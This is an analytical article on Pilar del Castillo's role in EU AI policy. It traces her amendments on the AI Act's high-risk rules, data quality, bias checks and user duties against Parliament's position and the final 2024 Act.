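# Pilar del Castillo on the EU AI Act, risk-based regulation and innovation

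## Del Castillo's role in EU digital law and how the AI Act works

Pilar del Castillo Vera, born in 1952, is a Spanish politician of the centre-right Partido Popular and has been a member of the European Parliament since July 2004. She is a professor of political science who ran Spain's public polling institute from 1996 to 2000 and was then minister of education, culture and sport under José María Aznar until 2004. She sits with the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) group and has worked mainly on energy, industry and telecommunications.

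Del Castillo's work on artificial intelligence centres on the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on the subject, in force since 1 August 2024. The Act takes a risk-based approach, so legal duties increase with the harm a use of AI could do. She proposed changes to the Act while it was going through Parliament and has commented on it since, but other members drafted and negotiated Parliament's text. The weight of her amendments and statements as evidence depends on that division of labour and on the offices she held at the time.

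### Offices, past and present

The most relevant of these offices is her seat on the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE). Committees do most of Parliament's legislative work, and their members go through a proposal article by article before the full Parliament votes. The EPP Group's *Pilar DEL CASTILLO VERA* page lists her as a current full member of ITRE and a substitute member of the Committee on Culture and Education and the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO). It lists no post devoted to AI.

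Del Castillo used to hold two posts concerned with artificial intelligence. In 2020 she joined the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA), a temporary body that began work that September and has since ended. AIDA studied the technology and recommended policy, while the permanent committees continued to handle legislation. She was also co-chair of the Intergroup on Artificial Intelligence and Digital. TU Wien's *Pilar del Castillo*, a biography from the 2019–2024 term, lists both posts.

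An intergroup is an informal forum where members from at least three political groups exchange views and meet civil society. The European Parliament recognises intergroups but forbids them to speak on its behalf, so the co-chair's post carried no power over legislation. *List of European Parliament intergroups finally completed* (Hansens) reported that Parliament's leaders settled the list that included this intergroup on 19 December 2019. Del Castillo was certainly co-chair on 24 April 2023, when her *Declaration of Financial Interests (Intergroup)* (del Castillo Vera, 2023) reported no outside support for the intergroup's activities. The post ended with that parliamentary term. The political groups agreed a new list of 28 intergroups on 11 December 2024, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament political groups agree on a list of 28 intergroups*, and none deals with AI or digital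 policy.

Her longest-held position in digital policy was outside Parliament's formal structure. Del Castillo chaired the European Internet Forum for 15 years and stepped down on 1 October 2024, at the event that the European Internet Forum's *Welcome Reception for the new European Parliament* (2024) describes. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian Social Democrat, took over. Del Castillo still belongs to the Forum's steering committee. (Older biographies, and one leftover sentence on the Forum's own site, still call her chair.)

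Three members of the European Parliament founded the European Internet Forum in March 2000 as a place for legislators and the technology sector to discuss internet policy. More than 50 members of Parliament now belong, free of charge, along with over 100 organisations. According to the Forum's *Political Leadership for Digital Society* page, it takes no policy positions and is funded entirely by fees from business members and from associate members such as trade associations, NGOs and universities. A large company pays €11,000 for 2026, while an association with no corporate members pays €550. Individual companies cannot sponsor events.

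Members of Parliament lead the Forum's debates but share control of its programme with the board. The steering committee, which sets strategy and approves events, includes up to 15 of them and the entire board. According to the European Internet Forum's *The driving forces behind our Forum* page, a Qualcomm executive chairs the board, and its other members include representatives of Microsoft, Cisco, Orange, Vodafone, Telefónica, Creative Commons and an alliance of small digital firms. So chairing the Forum involved regular contact with companies that EU digital law regulates. That contact doesn't imply a particular policy position; Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who co-led Parliament's work on the AI Act, sits on the same steering committee.

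Where del Castillo has had real drafting power is in telecoms and data law, as rapporteur. A rapporteur writes a committee's text on a proposal and, if the committee is in the lead, negotiates that text with the other institutions. Eurogas' *MEP Pilar del Castillo Vera* names three such files:

- the Telecoms Single Market Regulation of 2015, which contains the EU's net neutrality rules;
- the European Electronic Communications Code of 2018, the main EU telecoms law;
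- the Data Act of 2023, on who may access and use data, especially data from connected products.

She was also rapporteur earlier for the regulation governing BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, and for a report on cloud computing. She had no comparable role on the AI Act.

### How the AI Act sorts AI

The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Lawmakers did most of the sorting by risk in advance, rather than leaving it to companies, by listing practices, products and uses. A company's duties depend largely on which list, if any, covers its system.

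The Act bans practices in the highest risk tier. One is social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personal traits and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did.

Most of the Act's requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, which are legal and sit one level below the banned uses. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in the Act, in areas such as education, credit, policing and employment. Software that ranks job applicants is a standard example. In the original proposal, the Commission reasoned that such tools can affect people's livelihoods and repeat old patterns of discrimination, for instance against women, older workers or people with disabilities.

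Most of the duties for a high-risk system fall on the provider, the company or body that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider of a hiring tool has to run a risk management process, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and reach a suitable level of accuracy and cybersecurity. An employer that uses the tool is a deployer (a "user" in the 2021 proposal) and has lighter duties. It has to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and watch how it performs. An employer that puts its own brand on the tool or substantially modifies it becomes a provider and takes on the provider's duties.

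A system on the list of uses does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task such as sorting incoming documents by type. This exception does not apply if the system profiles individuals.

The Act sets transparency duties for systems that pose a smaller risk, which is that people will not realise AI is involved. A company offering a customer-service chatbot must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious, and anyone who publishes a deepfake generally has to disclose it. These duties can apply on top of the high-risk ones. All other systems, such as spam filters, face no specific requirements under the risk categories, although other laws, including data protection law, still apply.

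General-purpose AI fits this scheme badly. A large language model can draft a poem or screen a job application, and its developer may not know which uses will follow, so a law that sorts AI by use has little to hold on to. The final Act deals with this through separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. They must:

- keep technical documentation;
- give information to companies that build on the model;
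- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used in training.

Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A firm that turns someone else's model into a hiring tool is still the provider of a high-risk system and must meet all the obligations of one.

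Sorting AI systems by list lets a company find out early which rules it faces. However, two hiring tools can land in the same class even if one is much more likely to do harm. The Act also does not weigh a system's benefits against its risks when assigning the class, whereas EU medical device law lets a manufacturer justify some risks by the benefit to patients. For anyone who wanted the AI Act to burden industry less, the obvious issues were therefore how far the high-risk list should reach and which company in the supply chain should carry the duties.

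### How Parliament handled the proposal

An EU law of this kind starts with a proposal from the European Commission. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, each settle a position. Their negotiators then meet with the Commission in three-way talks, called trilogues, until they agree on a common text. The Council's timeline of the AI Act begins with the Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021.

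In Parliament, IMCO and the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) jointly led work on the Act. Their rapporteurs were Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act (vote)* (2023) minutes. ITRE gave an opinion, a set of amendments that one committee sends to the committees in charge. Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian member of del Castillo's EPP group, drafted the opinion.

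Maydell (2022), in *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy*, dated 3 March, welcomed the risk-based approach and asked for more help for start-ups and smaller firms. Much of that help was to come through regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under a regulator's supervision. Maydell also wanted the EU to adopt the definition of AI already negotiated by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, so that companies would not face different definitions inside and outside the EU.

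Some of the edits concerned which systems count as high-risk. Maydell deleted task allocation from the passage explaining why AI at work is high-risk, but kept hiring and promotion. Another edit would have made the requirements depend partly on how much the user relies on the system's output.

The Commission had proposed no separate rules for general-purpose AI. Maydell's draft treated a general-purpose system as having no intended purpose of its own and put the main burden on whoever gave it one, who would become the provider. The original developer would register the system in an EU database and offer technical help. Del Castillo proposed seven changes to the Act in the same month, while ITRE was debating this approach.

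Even at its strongest, an opinion left IMCO and LIBE to draft Parliament's overall position. Maydell's text "calls on" the two committees "to take into account" the amendments that follow, and they then had to combine their own members' ideas with those of other committees in a single report.

The Council adopted its position first, on 6 December 2022. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement* notes that the governments had by then added a new title for AI systems that can serve many purposes. IMCO and LIBE voted on their report on 11 May 2023. The full Parliament voted on 14 June, with 499 in favour, 28 against and 93 abstentions, as Citeline's *EU AI Act Proposal Adopted By Parliament In Landslide Plenary Vote* reported. This vote approved Parliament's negotiating position, not the final law, and sent the file back to the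 two committees for the talks.

Trilogue meetings took place in June, July, September and October 2023 (European Parliament, 2023), and the two sides reached a political agreement on 9 December (Radel-Cormann, *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act*, 2024). Detailed drafting and formal votes remained. The national governments' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024, IMCO and LIBE on 13 February, and the full Parliament on 13 March (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2024). The Council endorsed it in May. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* page, the Act was signed on 13 June, published on 12 July, and entered into force 20 days later.

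The AI Act's rules take effect in stages after its entry into force. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most high-risk rules were due later, and the AI omnibus, a law simplifying the Act, has postponed some of them further. The Council gave the omnibus its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to Aquí Europa's *La UE aprueba definitivamente el paquete de simplificación de la normativa* (2026).

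As a member of ITRE, del Castillo could propose changes to the Commission's text and try to get them into the committee's opinion, but she did not write the IMCO and LIBE report or negotiate the final text as a rapporteur. Her amendments are good evidence of what she wanted in March 2022, especially because an amendment has to give exact wording, though a joint amendment may reflect a compromise among its signatories. They are much weaker evidence of her influence on the Act. The political agreement came 21 months later, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had pushed general-purpose AI to the centre of the debate. A clause in the final Act that resembles one of her proposals could have come from her, Maydell, the lead committees or the Council.

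## Del Castillo's positions on AI regulation from 2018 to 2021

More than two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act, Del Castillo wrote about AI mainly as a problem of investment. In *Consolidating Europe's AI strategy*, an article for the magazine *The European Files*, she described AI as a layer across many sectors rather than a sector of its own. On this view, the gains from AI come less from a separate AI industry than from faster diagnosis in hospitals, safer transport and more efficient public offices. The article is undated, but she discusses the EU's Digital Europe funding programme as a new proposal, which the Commission made in June 2018.

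By del Castillo's figures, North American private investors put €12.1–18.6 billion into AI in 2016 and Asian ones €6.5–9.7 billion, while Europe managed only €2.4–3.2 billion. EU funds could not close a gap of that size. The Commission had raised its AI research spending by 70%, to €1.5 billion for 2018–2020, and wanted another €2.5 billion for AI from Digital Europe over seven years, roughly what private investors spent on AI in Europe in 2016 alone. Del Castillo therefore called EU research funds the "glue" between other people's efforts, not the main source of investment. She wanted Digital Europe to give small firms and public authorities places to test AI, and to provide common libraries of algorithms open to everyone.

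Del Castillo said little about regulation in the article. She asked for retraining for workers, ethics guidelines, and research on social, ethical and liability questions. She did not call for a binding law on AI or distinguish riskier uses from safer ones.

### The amendments of December 2020

By the end of 2020, the EU was moving toward a law on AI. The Commission had published a white paper on AI that February, and Parliament was preparing a non-binding resolution on the digital single market and the use of AI for consumers. Nicola Beer, a German liberal, drafted ITRE's opinion on the resolution. Del Castillo proposed 26 amendments to Beer's draft, all dated 21 December 2020, according to *26 Amendments of Pilar DEL CASTILLO VERA related to 2020/2216(INI)* (2020) on Parltrack, a website that republishes Parliament's records.

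Del Castillo wrote these 26 amendments with EPP colleagues. Parltrack's *26 Amendments of Cristian-Silviu BUŞOI related to 2020/2216(INI)* (2020) lists all of them under the name of a Romanian member, and Parltrack's *2 Amendments of Tomas TOBÉ related to 2020/2216(INI)* (2020) lists two of them under the name of a Swedish member. She therefore shared these positions with others in her group, and she may have compromised on some of the wording.

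Some amendments add a whole new paragraph, written entirely by the signatories. Others edit a paragraph of Beer's, and Parltrack prints the deleted and inserted words as one continuous text. This matters most for amendment 132, which says AI rules should rest on "soft regulation except for high-risk areas", the line closest to a risk-based approach. Soft regulation means guidelines, codes of conduct and voluntary standards. The continuous text does not show whether Beer wrote that phrase or the signatories added it. The phrase reads smoothly, without the broken joins that deletions leave in other amendments, so del Castillo and Buşoi probably wanted it there. They also deleted three of Beer's paragraphs entirely, including one that asked the Commission to pick winning companies and make them larger, so it seems fair to treat the soft-regulation line as one they accepted.

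In the same paragraph they asked for lasting rules rather than a law based on a "snapshot" of current technology, and they wanted all AI regulation to be technology-neutral and proportionate. A technology-neutral rule applies to what a system does, whatever technique it uses. For example, a duty to check hiring software for bias would cover both a neural network and a simple points table. A technology-neutral law can still become outdated. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by use rather than by technique, but it had no specific rules for general-purpose AI.

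Amendment 21 applies the idea of AI as a layer to who should supervise it. Healthcare, manufacturing and transport already have regulators. A company that puts AI into a medical scanner, for example, answers to the authorities for medical devices, and a separate AI authority could make it prove much the same things twice. The signatories wanted to strengthen the sector regulators and add a "complementary horizontal approach", meaning common rules across sectors. They therefore did not oppose a general AI law, but expected it to supplement existing supervision.

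In Amendment 19, on the total burden of regulation, the signatories reminded the Commission of its commitment to "one in, one out", under which it offsets each new burden on business by removing an existing one. They also complained of red tape, legal uncertainty and a fragmented digital market. One in, one out fits poorly with a risk-based approach, under which a burden is justified if the harm it prevents is serious enough, because it requires a matching cut even when both the new and old rules are justified.

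Two further amendments would allow for research and testing before a product reaches the market. In amendment 78, the signatories asked for research into all AI applications, and for regulatory sandboxes that would ensure the "right" of public and private institutions to research and develop AI for potentially high-risk uses. The worry is reasonable, because if strict duties apply to everything in a high-risk field, a university hospital might drop a diagnostic tool before anyone knows whether it works. The signatories also wanted a way for successful pilots to scale up. They did not say what would protect the patients, job applicants or borrowers who take part in a pilot.

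In amendment 112 they applied the same reasoning to data, calling for businesses to have greater freedom to use it "when it is not considered to be high risk", together with balanced rules on intellectual property and trade secrets. They also seem to have changed Beer's "big data" into "high quality training data", which better describes what developers need. But data has no fixed level of risk. Postcodes are harmless in a delivery app, but in credit scoring they can stand in for ethnic origin. The AI Act's later focus on uses can catch this risk, which a test based only on the data would miss.

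(A neighbouring amendment, number 47, favoured data sharing on a "predominantly voluntary" basis. Del Castillo went on to lead Parliament's work on the Data Act, which obliges makers of connected products to give users access to the data those products generate. On data, at least, she did not hold to voluntary measures.)

Amendment 136 explains the urgency. The signatories argued that companies always develop AI in an international context, and that "unclear and fragmented regulation" will drive innovative ones to build their products outside Europe. They objected to unclear and fragmented rules, not strict ones. Taken literally, their argument supports a single EU law with precise duties, since 27 national AI laws would be less clear and more fragmented.

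Across her amendments, del Castillo argued that AI is useful in nearly every sector, so Europe's growth depends on how widely companies adopt it. She argued that confusing or duplicated rules give developers a reason to leave Europe. She therefore wanted lawmakers to reserve binding rules for serious risks, rely on regulators who already know each sector, and leave research and low-risk data as free as possible.

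The claim that regulation drives companies away is the weakest step in the argument. The signatories offered no figures for it, and in amendment 68 they gave a different explanation, pointing to the lack of European venture capital and large differences in financing between member states. This is close to what del Castillo had written in 2018. If start-ups leave mainly because they cannot raise money, simpler AI rules will keep few of them. Both causes may contribute, but the amendments contain no evidence of how much each one matters. The later dispute over whether the AI Act harms innovation depends on the same question.

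### What the committee and Parliament kept

ITRE adopted its opinion on 18 March 2021 by 72 votes to none, with four abstentions. Del Castillo voted in favour, as did the Greens and Social Democrats who took part. The adopted text, the European Parliament's *Façonner l'avenir numérique de l'Europe* (2021), includes something from each of these six amendments, but the committee rewrote the ones that would have loosened rules most.

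| Amendment | What the signatories wanted | What ITRE adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | One in, one out; less red tape and fragmentation; clear market approval | Kept one in, one out and clear approval; dropped the complaint about red tape |
| 21 | Stronger sector regulators plus common rules | Kept, with finance added to the sectors |
| 78 | Sandboxes to ensure a right to develop potentially high-risk AI | Sandboxes as a secure test space; no mention of a right |
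| 112 | Freer use of data that is not high-risk | Wider access to anonymised, non-sensitive data, with protection of fundamental rights |
| 132 | Soft regulation outside high-risk areas; technology neutrality; no "snapshot" rules | Kept neutrality and the "snapshot" warning; replaced soft regulation with flexible rules built on existing law |
| 136 | Warning that companies will build elsewhere | Kept almost word for word |

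The change to amendment 112 is an improvement because a company can check whether data is anonymised and non-sensitive against data protection law, while "not high risk" had no definition. The change to amendment 132 is harder to judge. ITRE dropped the preference for soft regulation, but for high-risk sectors it asked only for a careful look at whether they needed a new regulatory approach.

The full Parliament adopted its resolution on 20 May 2021, a month after the Commission proposed the AI Act. It passed by 571 votes to 17, with 105 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Shaping the digital future of Europe*. Deirdre Clune, an Irish EPP member, had drafted the resolution. Before the committee vote in April, the EPP Group called for rules that are "human centric, risk-based and balanced" in *Make Europe frontrunner in Artificial Intelligence rules* (2021). Del Castillo's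 support for a risk-based approach was therefore in line with her group's position.

In *Digital future of Europe* (2021), the European Parliament called for the strictest requirements on the highest-risk uses of AI, including possible bans. It adopted amendment 78's sentence on research into all AI applications. It also supported sandboxes, provided they respected the precautionary principle, which allows lawmakers to act against a plausible danger before the evidence is complete. But it took the opposite position on soft regulation, writing that AI needs "effective legislation not only guidelines".

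### The AIDA amendments of December 2021

Exactly a year after the ITRE amendments, and eight months after the AI Act was proposed, AIDA members tabled amendments to a broad report on AI by Axel Voss, a German EPP member. Del Castillo signed several that Voss led. One was amendment 559, on police use of AI, for which the European Parliament lists 15 signatories. Others, in the European Parliament's *Amendments 826* (2021), concern enforcement (829 and 837) and sandboxes (839). Each amendment has 15 or 17 signatories, so her signature shows that she was willing to support it but gives little indication of what she wrote herself.

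In his draft, Voss called for a well-resourced mechanism to enforce AI law uniformly across the EU, and preferred a European AI Board to "a costly new EU Agency". The board would bring together national supervisors, data protection authorities, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, consumer representatives and standards bodies. Amendment 829 kept all of this and added interested business, research and civil society organisations, without voting rights.

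Rival amendments make the choice clearer. A group of Social Democrats around Ibán García del Blanco wanted the agency, because they thought a complex law needed a permanent body of experts. Benifei and Tudorache, the AI Act's rapporteurs, each proposed to delete the preference for a board. Andrus Ansip and other liberals also wanted companies on the board, but did not rule out giving them a vote. The EPP version would let industry speak and keep it out of decisions on its own supervision. (The final Act has a board of national representatives and a separate advisory forum for business and civil society. Nothing ties that arrangement to this amendment in particular.)

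In amendment 837 the signatories blamed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, for a low rate of compliance, again without giving a figure. They attributed this to the "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than courts and regulators can react. They concluded that checks after the fact are not enough and that the EU should also act beforehand, through sandboxes, standards, certification and public-private partnerships. This goes somewhat further than the 2020 amendments, because standards and certification, though lighter than a licence from a regulator, still require work from a company before it sells anything.

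The Greens and the EPP disagreed about sandboxes much less than their rhetoric might suggest. The Greens tabled almost the same description of them as the EPP members did in amendment 839. In both versions, developers would experiment under supervision, outside the strict application of the rules, and could challenge existing legislation. The EPP version added that sandboxes should "detect regulatory obstacles to innovation" and that the business models under test might protect users better than those the original rules had assumed. The EPP signatories therefore also saw sandboxes as a way to collect evidence against rules, and they expected some rules to prove worse for users than the alternative.

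### Two objections to the risk-based approach

All of these texts are based on the assumption that rules should be stricter when the risk of harm is higher. Martin Ebers, a legal scholar, supports that principle but criticises the AI Act for applying it inconsistently. For example, the Act's fixed lists can put a safe hiring tool and a harmful one in the same class.

Del Castillo's texts partly support Ebers. They call for proportionate rules, sector regulators who know the context, and a law that is not tied to the technology of one moment, all of which would bring duties closer to actual risk. The claim in amendment 839 about better business models comes close to weighing benefits against harms. But "soft regulation except for high-risk areas" has only two levels, and an "area" is less precise than a particular use. In its May 2021 resolution, Parliament asked the Commission for an objective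 method of calculating the risk of harm and warned against a "restrictive, binary approach". The 26 amendments contain no such method. They ask for thorough impact assessments (number 13), but of the Commission's proposals rather than individual AI systems. They also give a company with an unusually safe hiring tool no way to get it out of the high-risk group.

Alessandro Mantelero, also a legal scholar, has the more basic objection that an approach based mainly on risk gives too little weight to rights and to whether a society accepts a technology at all. If a city installs face-recognition cameras that are accurate, secure and well documented, the operator has dealt with most of the risks an engineer would list, but residents may still not want to be identified whenever they leave the house. The disagreement is over whether an interference with a right is one more harm to reduce or can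 rule out a use however well the operator manages it.

Del Castillo's texts offer less here. Amendment 16 mentions privacy and civil liberties, and amendment 100 mentions a "human-centric approach", but these appear as aims alongside competitiveness, with no procedure for resolving conflicts between them and it. Amendment 11 suggests that she and her co-signatories thought competitiveness came first, since they called digital competitiveness and economic growth "irreplaceable prerequisites" for an open and democratic society. Mantelero would presumably reverse that order.

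Del Castillo's best reply to Mantelero's concern is the ITRE opinion she voted for, in which the committee warned against social scoring and wanted people to be able to have high-risk automated decisions checked and corrected. These points took up only a few lines of a long compromise that nobody voted against, so they are weak evidence of her own priorities. The AIDA amendments would also have given civil society organisations a non-voting seat on the AI Board. Eva Kaili and four other Social Democrats proposed an EU agency that could approve or reject particular uses of algorithms in highly sensitive fields, which was much closer to Mantelero's concern. Del Castillo and her EPP colleagues preferred the board, which had no such power in their version.

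## The seven changes del Castillo proposed to the AI Act in March 2022

Del Castillo signed her 2020 and 2021 amendments with colleagues, so it is hard to judge how much of the wording was hers. Her seven amendments to the AI Act are clearer evidence of her own position, because the European Parliament's committee papers (2022) list her as the only signatory of each. Parltrack's *7 Amendments of Pilar DEL CASTILLO VERA related to 2021/0106(COD)* (2022) dates them all to 31 March 2022, four weeks after Maydell's draft opinion. She attached no written justification to any of them, so her reasons have to be inferred from the wording and from colleagues' explanations of similar amendments.

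All seven changes concern high-risk AI systems, for which she and her co-signatories had already accepted binding rules in 2020. They would have altered how demanding the duties for these systems are and who carries them. She left the scope of the category, including the list of high-risk uses, as the Commission had proposed it, and she proposed no change to the bans or the fines. She also proposed nothing on sandboxes, which she had argued for before and which Maydell's draft already covered at length.

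ITRE adopted its opinion on 14 June 2022 by 61 votes to 2, with del Castillo in favour. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022) contains no amendments to Articles 8, 17 or 28, which five of her seven proposals concerned. The committee rewrote the passages of Article 10 that she wanted to change, but its wording differed from hers. Her amendments compare as follows with the Commission's proposal, the position Parliament adopted in June 2023, and the final Act, which SpringLex (2024) reproduces.

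| Amendment | Commission, 2021 | Del Castillo, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 380 (Article 8) | High-risk systems must meet the requirements | Takes account of the state of the art and industry standards | Takes account of guidelines and the state of the art, including official standards | Takes account of intended purpose and the state of the art |
| 381 (Article 8) | Purpose and risk management count in meeting "those requirements" | Only the "relevant requirements", by type of risk | All requirements; adds foreseeable misuse | All requirements |
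| 414 (Article 10) | Examine data for possible biases | Only biases likely to affect physical health and safety or cause unlawful discrimination | Adds fundamental rights, and measures against bias | Same substance as Parliament |
| 418 (Article 10) | Data "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete" | Reasonable procedures to reduce errors and gaps, with duties for users too | Data vetted for errors and as complete as possible | Data error-free and complete "to the best extent possible" |
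| 476 (Article 17) | Providers need a quality management system | Providers and users need one | Providers only | Providers only |
| 477 (Article 17) | Scaled to the provider's size | Scaled to the provider's and user's size | Provider's size, without lowering protection | Same substance as Parliament |
| 493 (Article 28, now 25) | A company takes over the provider's duties if it rebrands or changes a high-risk system | Adds companies that put other AI to a high-risk use | Adds companies whose substantial modification makes other AI high-risk | Adds companies that make other AI high-risk by changing its purpose |

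### State of the art and type of risk

The Commission had already told providers to consider the "generally acknowledged state of the art" when choosing measures to manage risk. Amendment 380 would have applied that test to every high-risk requirement, including those on data, logging and human oversight. A regulator could not have faulted a hiring tool for failing to do what no known technique could do, but the provider would have had to keep up as techniques improved.

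Amendment 380 also mentions "industry standards", which is a more doubtful test. Under the Act, regulators presume that a system complies if it follows harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. An industry standard may be no more than what most companies do. If most sellers of hiring software never check it for age bias, a provider could argue that it need not check either. Two Social Democrats, Tsvetelina Penkova and Romana Jerković, used almost the same words in amendment 379 but also referred to harmonised standards and official specifications, which amendment 380 does not mention.

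Parliament's text and the final Act both refer to the state of the art in Article 8, and neither mentions industry standards there. The Council also referred to the state of the art in its December 2022 version, which Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) prints beside the other two institutions' texts. The phrase has at least three possible sources, so its appearance in the final Act is not evidence of del Castillo's influence.

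Amendment 381 was a small edit, but on a natural reading it would have exempted some high-risk systems from some requirements. The Commission wanted providers to consider a system's purpose when meeting "those requirements", meaning all of them. Del Castillo changed this to "the relevant requirements depending of the type of risks posed". Under her wording, the provider of a CV-ranking tool might accept the rules on bias but argue that those on robustness have little to do with the risks of hiring.

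Amendment 381 is a more precise version of the risk-based approach, and it partly answers the complaint that the Act's lists treat unlike systems alike. But under the Commission's proposal, providers of most listed high-risk systems, including hiring tools, already check their own compliance without an outside body. The amendment would have let the same companies judge which requirements were relevant, and del Castillo suggested no test for that judgement. Parliament did not adopt the idea, and it is not in the final Act. Every requirement applies, though a system's purpose and risk affect how the provider meets it.

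### Which biases a provider has to look for

Article 10 of the Commission's proposal required providers to examine their data "in view of possible biases" without specifying which ones. Taken literally, this task is endless, because any dataset over-represents something. Much of this over-representation is harmless, such as too many CVs in one typeface. Amendment 414 would have limited the search to biases likely to affect "physical health and safety" or to cause discrimination that EU law prohibits.

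Several other members wanted a limit of this kind, including Nicola Beer's group of liberals and four Polish members of the EPP. Their phrasing is so close to del Castillo's that they probably drew on the same source, perhaps a Council draft or an industry paper. Only del Castillo wrote "physical", which would have excluded bias that harms mental health, such as bias in a tool that decides which patients see a psychiatrist first.

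Her reference to unlawful discrimination also left gaps. In 2022 the EU's equality directives covered six grounds in employment, including age and disability, but only sex and racial or ethnic origin in services such as lending. The examination might therefore not have covered a credit model that undervalued older borrowers. It might also not have covered a bias that affected privacy or free expression without discriminating against anyone. Gianna Gancia and other members of Italy's right-wing Lega accepted a limit on which biases had to be examined, but included those with "some other impact on fundamental rights".

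ITRE, Parliament and the final Act also included fundamental rights. The final Act obliges providers to take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they find, whereas the Commission had asked them only to examine for bias. Like amendment 414, the final clause lists the biases that matter, but it protects more people and requires more of providers.

### Data quality: from results to procedures

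Amendment 418 is the most important of the seven. The Commission's proposal required the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". A single wrong entry would breach this requirement, however careful the provider had been.

Del Castillo's version would mostly require providers and users to make an effort. They would have to ensure that data is relevant and representative, and "establish reasonable procedures to mitigate errors and incomplete data sets". They would judge this by the system's purpose and context of use, and the whole duty would apply only "when technically feasible and necessary to avoid harm".

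(The official text has a flaw. The words "free of errors and complete" still stand at the end of her sentence, where they make no grammatical sense. She almost certainly meant to strike them out, since keeping them would defeat the purpose of the amendment.)

The case against the Commission's wording is strong. Suppose a provider trains a hiring tool on 200,000 old job applications. Scanning software will have misread some of them, applicants will have exaggerated in others, and the employer may never have recorded how well the people it hired performed. Nobody could certify this data as free of errors, and it is unclear what a "complete" set of job applications would be. If every company breaks a rule, regulators can choose whom to punish, and honest providers cannot know when they have done enough. Henna Virkkunen, a Finnish EPP member who became the EU commissioner for digital policy in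 2024, called such requirements "not realistic" in the justification for her own amendment. The Commission seems to have had doubts too. In its explanatory recital, it called only for data that was "sufficiently" relevant, representative, error-free and complete for its purpose, which is milder than the binding article.

Seven other amendments in ITRE, numbers 419 to 425, softened the same sentence. They came from members across the political spectrum, from Elena Kountoura of The Left to Robert Roos of the conservative ECR group. Almost nobody who proposed a change to the sentence defended its requirement of perfection.

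The objection to amendment 418 is that it went further than necessary. The other seven members or groups still required the data to be as good as possible or good enough for its purpose. Under del Castillo's text, a provider could meet the part on errors by following a reasonable procedure, even if the data stayed poor. If the hiring tool then rejected qualified women, a regulator would ask whether the company had followed such a procedure, and an applicant who lost a job because of bad data might find that nobody had broken this rule.

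The condition "necessary to avoid harm" makes the problem worse, because companies check data partly to discover harms they did not expect. A provider that sees no danger in advance could skip the check that would have revealed one. The condition also applied to relevance and representativeness, for which the Commission's standard was much easier to meet than its standard for errors.

One advantage of her wording is that a regulator can inspect a procedure and courts are used to deciding what is reasonable, whereas nobody can measure how far a dataset is from complete. The rest of the Act would also have stayed in place, including the duty to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. But amendment 414 would have narrowed the examination for bias, and together with amendment 418 it would have left noticeably less protection than either change alone. A phrase such as "to the best extent possible"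 removes the impossible demand without adding new conditions, so the reasons for softening the Commission's text give little support to amendment 418 in particular.

For data quality, ITRE chose the phrases "best possible efforts" and "appropriately vetted for errors". Elsewhere in Article 10, it added that providers should meet the quality criteria as far as technically feasible, which is close to one of del Castillo's conditions. The full Parliament kept both the vetting for errors and the feasibility exception. The final Act drops that exception and requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete in view of its purpose. The ITRE amendment nearest to this wording came from Kountoura, a member of The Left, and the Council had adopted very similar language in 2022. The final clause is softer than the Commission's, but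 that is not enough to credit del Castillo with it.

### New duties for users

The Commission's proposal made the developers of AI systems responsible for the quality of training data. Del Castillo's Amendment 418, which begins "Providers and users shall", would have extended that responsibility to the developers' customers, such as the employers, banks and hospitals that the final Act calls deployers.

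The Commission's proposal required providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, which is a set of written policies and procedures for following the rules, from testing to reporting accidents. Amendment 476 would have required one from "providers and users", to ensure compliance with the Act "and corresponding obligations". Amendment 477 would have scaled the system to the size of the user's organisation as well as the provider's.

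These amendments would therefore have moved some burdens as well as reducing others. If a software company sold a hiring tool to 500 employers, the Commission's text would have required only the company to have a quality management system. Del Castillo's amendments would have required each employer to have one too, making 501 in total. Smaller employers could have kept theirs simple, but would still have needed one.

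A reasonable argument for this is that much of the harm from a hiring tool depends on the employer, who might set the cut-off score too high, use the tool for jobs it was not built for, or ignore complaints. The developer often cannot see any of these things. Other members also wanted users to do more. Kountoura and the Social Democrats asked users to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and ITRE's opinion would have made them register each high-risk use in an EU database.

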